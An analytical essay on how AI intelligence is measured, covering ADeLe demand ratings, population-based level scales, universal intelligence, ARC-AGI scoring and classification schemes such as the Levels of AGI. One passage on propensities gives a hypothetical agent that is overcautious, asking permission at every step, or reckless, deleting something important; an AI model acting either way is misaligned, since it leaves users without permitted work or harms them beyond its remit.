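On familiar tasks, the demand ratings do no better than the trained Llama, but training with them took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for Llama. The ratings are more accurate than Llama on unfamiliar benchmarks, where their predicted probabilities also have a smaller average error, about 4 percentage points compared with 12.

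The single difficulty rating comes closer to matching the demand ratings. It trails them by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a general method should be most useful. For the two larger models trained on R1's outputs, the single rating does slightly better, at 0.70 and 0.71 against 0.69 and 0.70. The demand ratings lead slightly for o1, at 0.71 against 0.67. Their weak results on these models matter more than the average because the leading models now reason before they answer.

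Zhou and colleagues blame the benchmarks for having too few very hard questions, which makes strong models difficult to predict, and for leaving out some combinations of demands. Both explanations are plausible, and a larger battery could test them.

Using only five of the 18 scales plus unguessability, the prediction score on unfamiliar benchmarks is still 0.74. However, the most useful scales vary between model families, and a shorter list would explain fewer failures.

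Zhou and colleagues also predict success from the ability profile, which the predictions above do not use. They subtract the demand from the ability on each scale and convert the difference, d, into a probability, σ(d), using the item response formula with a discrimination of 1. They then combine these probabilities and the chance of a lucky guess using the same kind of generalised mean that Fourati applied to domain scores. Of the three exponents they tried, 0.25 worked best, with an average score of 0.76.

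In the example with four abilities, the differences between ability and demand are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give probabilities of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Leaving out guessing, their generalised mean is 57%, although the example was meant to show a clear failure. The formula lets strong abilities make up for the weak one. A stricter formula would predict failure here, but the geometric mean, which penalises weak abilities more, did worse overall at telling successes from failures. The idea that a system fails when one ability falls short has less support than the headline predictions.

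### Checking the ratings against people

Five people used the rubrics to rate 50 questions on each scale. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is complete agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. They then reached a consensus using the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers after seeing those of the group. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86.

Individual ratings can still be badly wrong. GPT-4o assigned level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences to a question about the results of fertilisation, while the human raters assigned it level 0.

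GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. This was still true when Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from DeepSeek-V3 and from a small Llama model, which suggests that the reason wasn't that GPT-4o had rated questions as hard because it found them hard itself. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the predictions were almost as good as before.

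The researchers call their method "comprehensive, scalable and standardising", according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. The method is scalable because a language model does the rating, but it is less clearly comprehensive, since the test battery contains only text and leaves out navigation, images and robotics.

Agreement between raters also cannot show that the levels are comparable across scales. Five raters may all agree that one question is level 4 for logic and another is level 4 for attention, even if far more of the population could answer the logic question.

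### Tying the levels to the world's population

The designers of ADeLe intended each step up a scale to mean that about ten times fewer people would succeed. Romero and colleagues, who include several of the designers, tested this and proposed a way to correct the scales. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and the base B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If everyone succeeds, the level is 0. If 3% succeed, the level is 1.5 when B is 10, 2.2 when B is 5 and 1.0 when B is 32.

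Choosing a base is like choosing between feet and metres, because it only changes the unit. Switching from base 10 to base 5 multiplies every level by 1.43. Any base would work, as long as every ability used the same one.

A logarithmic scale also distinguishes between rare achievements better than DeepMind's percentiles do. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3, and a question that one in a million can answer is at level 6. Human data cannot set the scale at level 10 or above, because level 10 would mean one person in ten billion, and fewer people than that are alive.

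Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues had five language models estimate p. The questions came from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests. Each model received a question, the success rate of the people who had attempted it, and a description of those people. It then estimated how a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would do, allowing for age, education, health and forgetting. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA had worked out a man's walking speed from a formula for his footprints.

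The researchers could check only a smaller step of this kind. They asked the models to estimate the success rate for everyone who took the test, given the rate for one subgroup, such as women or pupils from one country.

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the models | 0.03–0.04 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Average error if the subgroup's rate is left unchanged | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Correlation of the models' estimates with the true rates | 0.92–0.98 | 0.53–0.71 |
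| Correlation of the unchanged rates with the true rates | 0.95 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 is three percentage points. On ICAR, the models clearly improved on the subgroup's rate. On TIMSS, three of the five did worse than the unchanged rate, and the other two did barely better. The comparison is rough because the paper averages the two sets of figures differently.

Estimating results for the whole world requires much more extrapolation, and the models disagreed. For TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual success rates by 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. If 60% of pupils answered a question correctly, a world estimate 9 points lower would put the question at level 0.3 on a base 10 scale, and one 44 points lower would put it at level 0.8. No data exist to show which is closer to the truth.

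The errors also varied by country. In a group of mainly Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England and Australia, the estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the true results. In a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. Romero and colleagues argue that the method is sensitive to cultural distance rather than failing at random. Even if they are right, a scale meant to represent the world cannot rely on estimates that work only for the first group.

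### Steps of different sizes

Romero and colleagues used these estimates to calculate a separate base for each ability or group of abilities. They plotted the level implied by the estimated human success rate against the level from the rubric and fitted a straight line. A steeper line gave a larger base.

| Scale | Fitted base | How many times rarer success becomes after two steps |
|---|---|---|
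| Volume | 32 | 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 300 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 10 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If these bases are roughly right, the original ability profiles misrepresent a system's relative strengths. A model that scores 4 for both attention and comprehension looks equally good at them, even though going from level 2 to level 4 makes success about 300 times rarer among people on the attention scale and only 2.6 times rarer on the comprehension scale. Comparing two models on the same scale is safer, because both scores use the same steps. After correcting for the differences between scales, Romero and colleagues find that AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

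The bases are very uncertain. Each line goes through at most five points, and few of the questions with human data are hard. For modelling other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so people seemed to do better on questions with higher demands. The researchers attribute this to too few examples at levels 3 and 4.

Collecting enough data on hard questions would be difficult. On a base 10 scale, one person in 100,000 can answer a level 5 question, so a tester would need about a million people to expect ten correct answers. The largest samples in the study came from PISA and TIMSS, which each tested more than 360,000 pupils, but most of their questions were designed to be much easier than that. Another of the five sources had only 189 people, all from the United States and Britain. Reviews of human baselines often criticise such narrow samples.

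About 25% of people will get a four-option multiple-choice question right by guessing, however hard it is, so its level can't rise much above 0.6 on a base 10 scale. All the ICAR questions in the study are multiple-choice, as are those from UK Biobank, a large health study. Unless the estimates correct for guessing, hard questions will look too easy and the fitted bases will be too low, which could be one reason some of them are close to 1.

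More human testing would help with most of these problems. Testers could start with countries where the language models' estimates are poor, and use harder questions that require a written answer.

### From abilities to tendencies

Demand levels describe what a system can do, but a system's tendencies also affect whether it causes harm. Zhou and colleagues suggested adding rubrics for tendencies that matter for safety or fairness. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of their co-authors, who admits to being somewhat biased in the method's favour, argues that this could help test whether AI systems behave as intended and whether people can keep control of them.

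*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) takes up this extension. It is about measuring tendencies, which it calls propensities, and it uses ADeLe's 18 scales to describe the abilities each prompt requires. Its first author, Daniel Romero-Alvarado, also worked on the world-population scales.

Ability ratings can help distinguish between possible causes of a failure. Suppose an AI agent transfers money without checking the account number. It may be careless or unable to find the number. If the check requires no more than level 2 of any ability and the agent is at level 5 in all of them, carelessness is the more likely explanation.

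A tendency needs a different kind of curve from an ability. More ability should never make a system less likely to succeed, but an agent can be too cautious as well as too reckless. If it asks permission before every step, it is of little use, and if it never asks, it may delete something important. The chance of success should therefore be highest within a range. A simple curve with this shape is

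P = σ(3(x − l)) × σ(3(u − x))

where σ is the same function as before, x is the system's level of caution, and l and u are the lowest and highest levels that suit the task. The 3 sets how sharply success falls outside that range. If the suitable range is from 2 to 4, a system at level 3 has a 91% chance of success, while systems at levels 1 and 5 both have a chance of about 5%.

Someone also has to decide what range suits each task. Testers can usually check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, but a bank and a games studio might reasonably disagree about how often an agent should ask before it acts.

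## Defining intelligence without using people as the standard

Standards based on human abilities, human working hours or the share of people who can answer a question all tie the measurement of AI to one species. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to replace such standards with a mathematical definition that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots.

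Part of their case is that a norm-referenced score such as IQ would not suit machines, since one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude. Human tests can also mislead when the test-taker works differently. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a visual test would underrate them. Machines have an advantage on some parts of intelligence tests, such as remembering digits and doing sums, which are trivial for a computer. Psychologists can draw conclusions from a person's score on number puzzles partly because no person is just a collection of tricks for solving them, but a program can be. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, recall that fairly simple, specialised programs had scored reasonably well on some typical IQ tests.

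Alan Turing's imitation game, the best-known test of machine intelligence, depends on people even more. A machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person in a typed conversation, so it has to make deliberate typing errors and hide how fast it does arithmetic. Legg and Hutter mention a contest in which a real person failed, and one judge explained that no human being would know that much about Shakespeare.

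### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter condensed dozens of informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but if the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Rewards let a tester set a goal without using language, as animal trainers do with food.

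The formal definition is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence and μ (mu) is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

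Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test.

Suppose only three environments existed. The first rewards an agent for alternating between two actions, the second rewards it only after it has climbed a slide, and the third is chess. The program lengths here are invented, and a real chess program would be far longer.

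| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Simple learner: reward | Contribution | Chess program: reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1000 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| Slide | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.0188 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Υ | | | | 0.119 | | 0.016 |

The learner scores about seven times as high as the chess program, although it never wins at chess. Legg and Hutter wanted this kind of result. They point out that a slight change to the rules of chess would have made IBM's computer Deep Blue useless without human help, while Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

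They were less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, so they wondered whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms.

### Why nobody can compute it

Finding K(μ) requires knowing that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some of the shorter programs never stop running, and no general method can tell which ones. A researcher can therefore find a short program but cannot, in general, prove that it is the shortest. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the definition's two major limitations. The sum also covers infinitely many environments.

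Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. In practice they check for many and accept that they may have missed one. The comparison is a reasonable defence of the definition, but anyone who wants a score has to choose a finite set of environments and a way to weight them.

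### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. If a language had a built-in command for chess, the program describing the chess environment would be very short. Suppose the three environments take 5, 7 and 2 bits in such a language. The learner's score then falls to 0.030 and the chess program's rises to 0.254, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

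The choice of reference machine matters less when researchers measure the complexity of a string. A translator lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. However, a translator of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

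Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score by almost the full range from 0 to 1. In their example, an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that happens to make the right first move then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of what else it can do.

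Leike and Hutter apply this to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but by definition it has the highest possible universal intelligence. If its first move leads to a state that never gives any reward, however, it scores close to zero. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

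One can object that these machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of a natural machine that excludes them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to some trusted machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

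Even with a sensible machine, simple environments dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but the score depends almost entirely on the rest, so a genius who is careless with trivial tasks would do badly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of the same evidence, and showing that an intelligence test should consist mostly of simple worlds takes a further argument.

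### Turning the definition into a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for any system, living or artificial, at any level of ability and any speed. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate with more time. The test starts with very simple environments and short sessions, then adjusts the complexity and session length to the test-taker's level.

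They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a version that also counts running time, which makes it computable. They also allow only environments where the agent's actions can always affect its rewards. This rules out "heaven" and "hell", where rewards stay high or low whatever the agent does. Rewards must run from −1 to 1 and average zero for an agent that acts at random, so that an agent can't score well just because an environment gives high rewards.

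A fast agent could exploit the timing by acting at random until it got lucky, then stopping to protect its average. To prevent this, the scoring rule counts only the agent's earliest moves. The fraction counted equals the fraction of the session that had passed when the agent last moved. If an agent makes ten moves in the first minute of a ten-minute session and then stops, only its first move counts.

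In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without the need to calculate K. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would average zero.

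With 100,000 turns per environment, five learning programs finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. A crude program that only tracked the average reward for each action came last, and an approximation of AIXI came first, though it needed the long runs to do so. The results barely changed when Legg and Veness altered details of the reference machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape. This is some evidence that the choice of machine matters less in practice than in Leike and Hutter's worst cases, but all the variants were similar versions of one language. The test is also impractical for people, who would need 111 hours to complete a single environment at four seconds a turn.

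### The same test for people and a simple program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a much shorter test based on Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's ideas. They gave it to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation.

The test-taker moves between a few connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around the same cells in repeating patterns and leave rewards and penalties behind. Nobody tells the test-taker which is which. Human test-takers saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, since a skull for Evil would have given an unfair hint. Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells and 350 moves in total.

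People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random play would average zero. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, and complexity was more closely linked to Q-learning's scores than to people's.

Some conditions favoured the algorithm. The researchers tried 400 combinations of settings to find the best for this type of environment, and they could reset the algorithm between exercises, which is impossible with people. The sample was also small. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt a longer test would have helped people, who already found some harder patterns very difficult. They do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they conclude the test was not general enough. They mainly blame the weighting, which favours very simple patterns and leaves little room for social ability or for building on earlier knowledge.

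This conclusion assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. A supporter of universal intelligence could instead accept the scores, since Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not do especially well. But few people would use an intelligence test whose scores do not distinguish a university lecturer from a small table of numbers. Anyone who rejects the test for this reason is still using people as a standard for judging the test, even if not for judging the machine.

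### Efficiency at learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet gave prior knowledge a central place in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of it with built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. For a single task, a simplified version is

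efficiency = (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at a game, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 990. If efficiency is skill divided by the sum of knowledge and experience, the first is 50 times as efficient, because its sum is 20 and the other's is 1,000.

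Legg and Hutter had rejected efficient use of physical resources as a criterion for intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. But they noted that their own measure rewards agents that learn quickly from data. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses a broader doubt about whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

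Chollet's full definition uses the same mathematics of program length as universal intelligence, so nobody can calculate it directly either. He also says general AI should be compared with human intelligence and start from similar prior knowledge. His test, now called ARC-AGI, is designed to hold that knowledge constant.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Each ARC-AGI-1 task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then has two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tasks require no language or facts about the world, only "core knowledge" that children typically have before the age of four, such as the idea of an object and elementary arithmetic.

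Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. AI stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025 with more complex rules. Between two and ten members of the public tried each of its tasks, and at least two of them solved it.

ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported that by December 2025 the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task. A system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers reached 54%, at about $30 per task. These scores are now a year old.

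The test was also becoming less effective at controlling for prior knowledge. While ARC Prize was checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. By Chollet's definition, that data counts as experience and should lower the model's efficiency, but the test score does not correct for it.

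### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of available actions, but no instructions. It has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each completed level as

S = (h/a)²

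where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The maximum for a level is 115%. Later levels count for more, as *Schema* (2026) explains.

The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that reasoning is not counted, so a system can think about each move for as long as it likes. The score also does not account for anything before the game, so a model that has trained on the public games, or on thousands of similar ones, would get the same credit for the same actions as a person who has never seen anything like them. The test therefore measures efficiency within a game, which is only part of Chollet's definition.

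### The human study

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and got the same information as the AI systems. If a game was too hard for people, ARC Prize revised it or left it out.

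The foundation describes the test as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people beat each game. This does not mean that a typical person can beat them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only 2 of 14 beat another.

ARC Prize originally set each level's baseline at the number of actions the second-best player took. It switched to the median because a single lucky run could set too high a standard. But the median includes only people who finish the level, and few people finish the last levels of the hardest games. In one public game, 2 of 12 players completed the final level. Baselines can therefore be least reliable for the final levels, which count most toward the score.

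With the switch, ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for each level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer keep an excellent player below 100% overall. A score of 100% therefore no longer guarantees that an AI matched or beat the median player's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize says it means that. If two levels counted equally, a system could score 115% on one and 85% on the other and still average 100%.

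### From 1% to 99.9%

The best AI system scored 12.58% in a July 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. Frontier models then scored about 1% on the full test until September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

The lower figure, 62.7%, reflects both how many levels Astra completed and how efficiently it completed them. Astra could have completed them all, using about 26% more actions than the human baseline on every level, or it could have been as efficient as people on most levels and failed the rest. The higher figure means that, with better software for its memory, Astra learned the games in about as few actions as the median player.

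That is strong evidence that AI can learn an unfamiliar task efficiently, but it does not show how Astra did it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that a model may act like a person without having formed the same ideas about the game. It also argues that human-like efficiency should not define good reasoning.

### How much of the human standard remains

ARC-AGI depends on people for the knowledge it assumes, the tasks it includes and, in the third version, the unit of its score. Chollet has also proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A machine that could solve problems beyond any human would get no credit for them, because ARC Prize removes games that people cannot solve.

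Leike and Hutter's result is a good defence of the first of these choices. Any test of general learning has to favour some environments over others. Universal intelligence does this implicitly, through its reference machine, while Chollet states his preference openly. Human core knowledge is only one candidate, though. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so a test would resemble the real world without being based on any one species.

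The scoring is less suited to ranking systems that surpass people. Each level's score is capped at 115%, which a system reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. A system that uses half as many actions as the baseline scores no higher. ARC Prize could remove the cap, or compare each system with the shortest known solution instead of the median player. Either change would extend the scale past human efficiency, but only on games that people can already win.

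## Maps and classifications of AI systems

The proposals described so far all aim to give a system a score or a set of scores. Other researchers have tried to map the full range of minds and place machines within it, while governments have sorted AI systems into classes to set different rules for each. Neither approach needs a unit of intelligence, but both require deciding which differences between systems matter.

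### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed exploring a space of many possible minds and rejected the idea of a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. The minds in this space differ in their mental skills and in the software-like designs behind them. Ball (2022) recounts the proposal in *The Book of Minds* and says that Sloman wanted the discussion to draw on what scientists had learned about animals and computers.

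Later writers included more kinds of minds in the space. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. If he is right, nobody can map minds by listing them all, so a map has to place them along a few chosen dimensions.

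The oldest choice was a single dimension. Sixteenth-century drawings of the *scala naturae*, the great chain of being, rank all creatures on one ladder. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test" (1995) also has floors, but it sorts creatures by how they adapt. Bhatnagar and colleagues collected these and many newer maps, including the following:

| Map | What it covers | How it places them | Data |
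|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | Living things and machines | Computing speed and storage | No measurements of minds |
| Yampolskiy (2014) | All kinds of minds | Overlapping shapes of arbitrary size and position | None |
| Shanahan (2016) | A wide range of minds | Human-likeness and consciousness | None |
| Gray and colleagues (2007) | Many kinds of being, from robots to dead people | Agency and experience | A survey of opinions |
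| Herrmann and colleagues (2007) | Children, chimpanzees and orangutans | Physical and social skills | Test results |
| Balakhonov and Rose (2017) | Crows and monkeys | Working memory | Test results |

The maps that include test results cover only a few kinds of mind. This is hard to avoid, because every mind on such a map has to be able to take the same test. A researcher can give a child and a chimpanzee the same practical problem, since both have eyes, hands and an interest in food, but can't give it to a chatbot, which has none of these.

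The survey by Gray and colleagues has both wide coverage and real data, but it measures how much mind people attribute to a robot, which may have little to do with what the robot can do.

Maps with data have improved since 2018 but have not become much broader. In 2026 researchers at Stirling and the Max Planck Institute compiled the largest available dataset on how great apes think, according to the University of Stirling's *World's largest great ape cognition dataset offers new insights*. The dataset should allow a much better map, but only of one small group of animals.

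### The atlas of intelligence

Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed an atlas that would have combined an inventory of minds, a catalogue of behavioural tests and a shared store of results. Researchers from many fields would have added to all three.

Besides people, animals and AI systems, the inventory would have covered plants, corporations, swarms, people with technological enhancements, extinct species and obsolete programs. It could even have included imaginary beings, for the sake of speculation.

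Users of the atlas would have chosen their own axes, because researchers disagree about which attributes matter. They would have combined test results into measures of broader skills, and could also have added physical traits, for example by plotting memory against computing effort. Where a region of the map was empty, they could have asked whether anything could exist there.

Bhatnagar and colleagues expected the atlas to have several uses:

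- Someone who claims that AI is "at the level of the rat" could put a rat's profile next to a program's and see where they differ.
- Policy makers could follow the direction of AI over several years and look for signs that it was heading somewhere dangerous.
- People could check whether they treat animals and machines in a way that fits their measured traits.
- Researchers could extend Morgan's canon to machines. This is a rule in animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough.
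- Schools and museums could use it to teach the public about different kinds of intelligence.

A preliminary survey of potential users was mostly positive. But tests that work across species and kinds of AI were missing, and Bhatnagar and colleagues hoped the atlas would encourage people to create them. This left it unclear what the first version would contain.

The project later became more modest, closer to a guide to the literature than to a store of test results. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Atlas of Intelligences* describes a single accessible resource that would collect and synthesise research on everything "from humans to hagfish". The Cambridge centre ran a scoping study, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, to ask potential users what made research on intelligence hard to access and what they would find useful. *The Atlas of Intelligences*,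 by Boyle, Cooperrider and colleagues, reports the results and identifies the difficulty of finding and interpreting work from very different disciplines as one of the field's main problems.

There is no sign of a finished atlas. The centre still describes the scoping study as its first step and tells readers to watch for announcements. In 2025 the same foundation put nearly $2.8 million into three research hubs on diverse intelligences, according to *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs* (2025). Something like an atlas was still needed. *Mathematics of Intelligences 2024* (2025), a white paper from IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, found that the fields studying intelligence remained largely disconnected, partly because they lacked a common framework and mathematical language.

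Researchers have built some of what the atlas needed, though only for AI. ADeLe's rated questions and ability profiles are a useful part of this, but they don't cover animals or, so far, robots.

### Levels of AGI

Classifications have had more success than maps, perhaps because a rule for sorting systems can be useful before there is much data. The best-known classification by ability is the "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced in a Google DeepMind paper (2023). It sorts systems by performance (how well they do compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they do that well).

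| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None in 2023 |
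| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, a chess engine | None in 2023 |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare a system only with fluent, literate English speakers. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level is the standard it reaches on most of them, even if it does better on a few.

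The general ratings date from September 2023 and don't describe today's models. METR recently found that models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, which would put them well above level 1 on those tasks. It is harder to decide whether any model is now a "Competent AGI", because Morris and colleagues did not supply a benchmark or specify what share of tasks counts as "most".

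That share can make a large difference to a system's level. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on eight tasks out of ten and does no better than an unskilled person on the other two. It is an Expert AGI, at level 3, if "most" means more than half, but only at level 1 if "most" means 90%. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high but below 100%, and leave it as an open research question.

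The calculator is also oddly placed. It beats everyone at arithmetic, so by performance it belongs at level 5 with Stockfish. Morris and colleagues put it at level 0 because it isn't AI. That judgement depends on how the calculator works, but one of their own principles is to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) tried to refine the scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which proposes five levels of generality for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they objected to having only two categories, "narrow" and "general", and based their levels on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. These levels would separate an agent that can do all of a company's bookkeeping from a program that can only play chess, while a two-way split might call both narrow.

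*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), named after a scale that ranks civilisations by their energy use, replaces descriptions with numerical thresholds. For example, a "self-improving" system must keep gaining ability per unit of resources in at least one domain for at least seven consecutive days, and leave a record of its changes that auditors can check. Auditors could apply such a rule more consistently than a word like "most". But the thresholds are defaults that each field may tighten, so the same label could still mean different things in different fields.

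Aguilera Briones asks who controls the classification. Google DeepMind published the levels openly, but there is no fixed procedure for revising them or choosing the benchmarks, and both tasks remain tied to the company. Burnell and colleagues, whose list of ten faculties is meant to supply the missing measurements, also work there.

### Classification by use and risk

For a regulator, a system's ability may matter less than where people use it. The OECD (2022) published a framework for classifying AI systems along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. Unlike the OECD's later ability scales, this framework does not compare AI with people. It consists of questions about a system in a particular setting, and the answers describe the system but are not combined into a level.

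The OECD had people try the questions on several systems. Some of the answers were:

| Question | Credit scoring | AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 for creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it? | Bank employees | Expert engineers | Amateurs |
| Can people opt out? | No | To some extent, if released | Yes |
| Could it affect human rights? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would a disruption affect essential services? | Yes | No | No |
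| How autonomous are its actions? | Low | High | Low |

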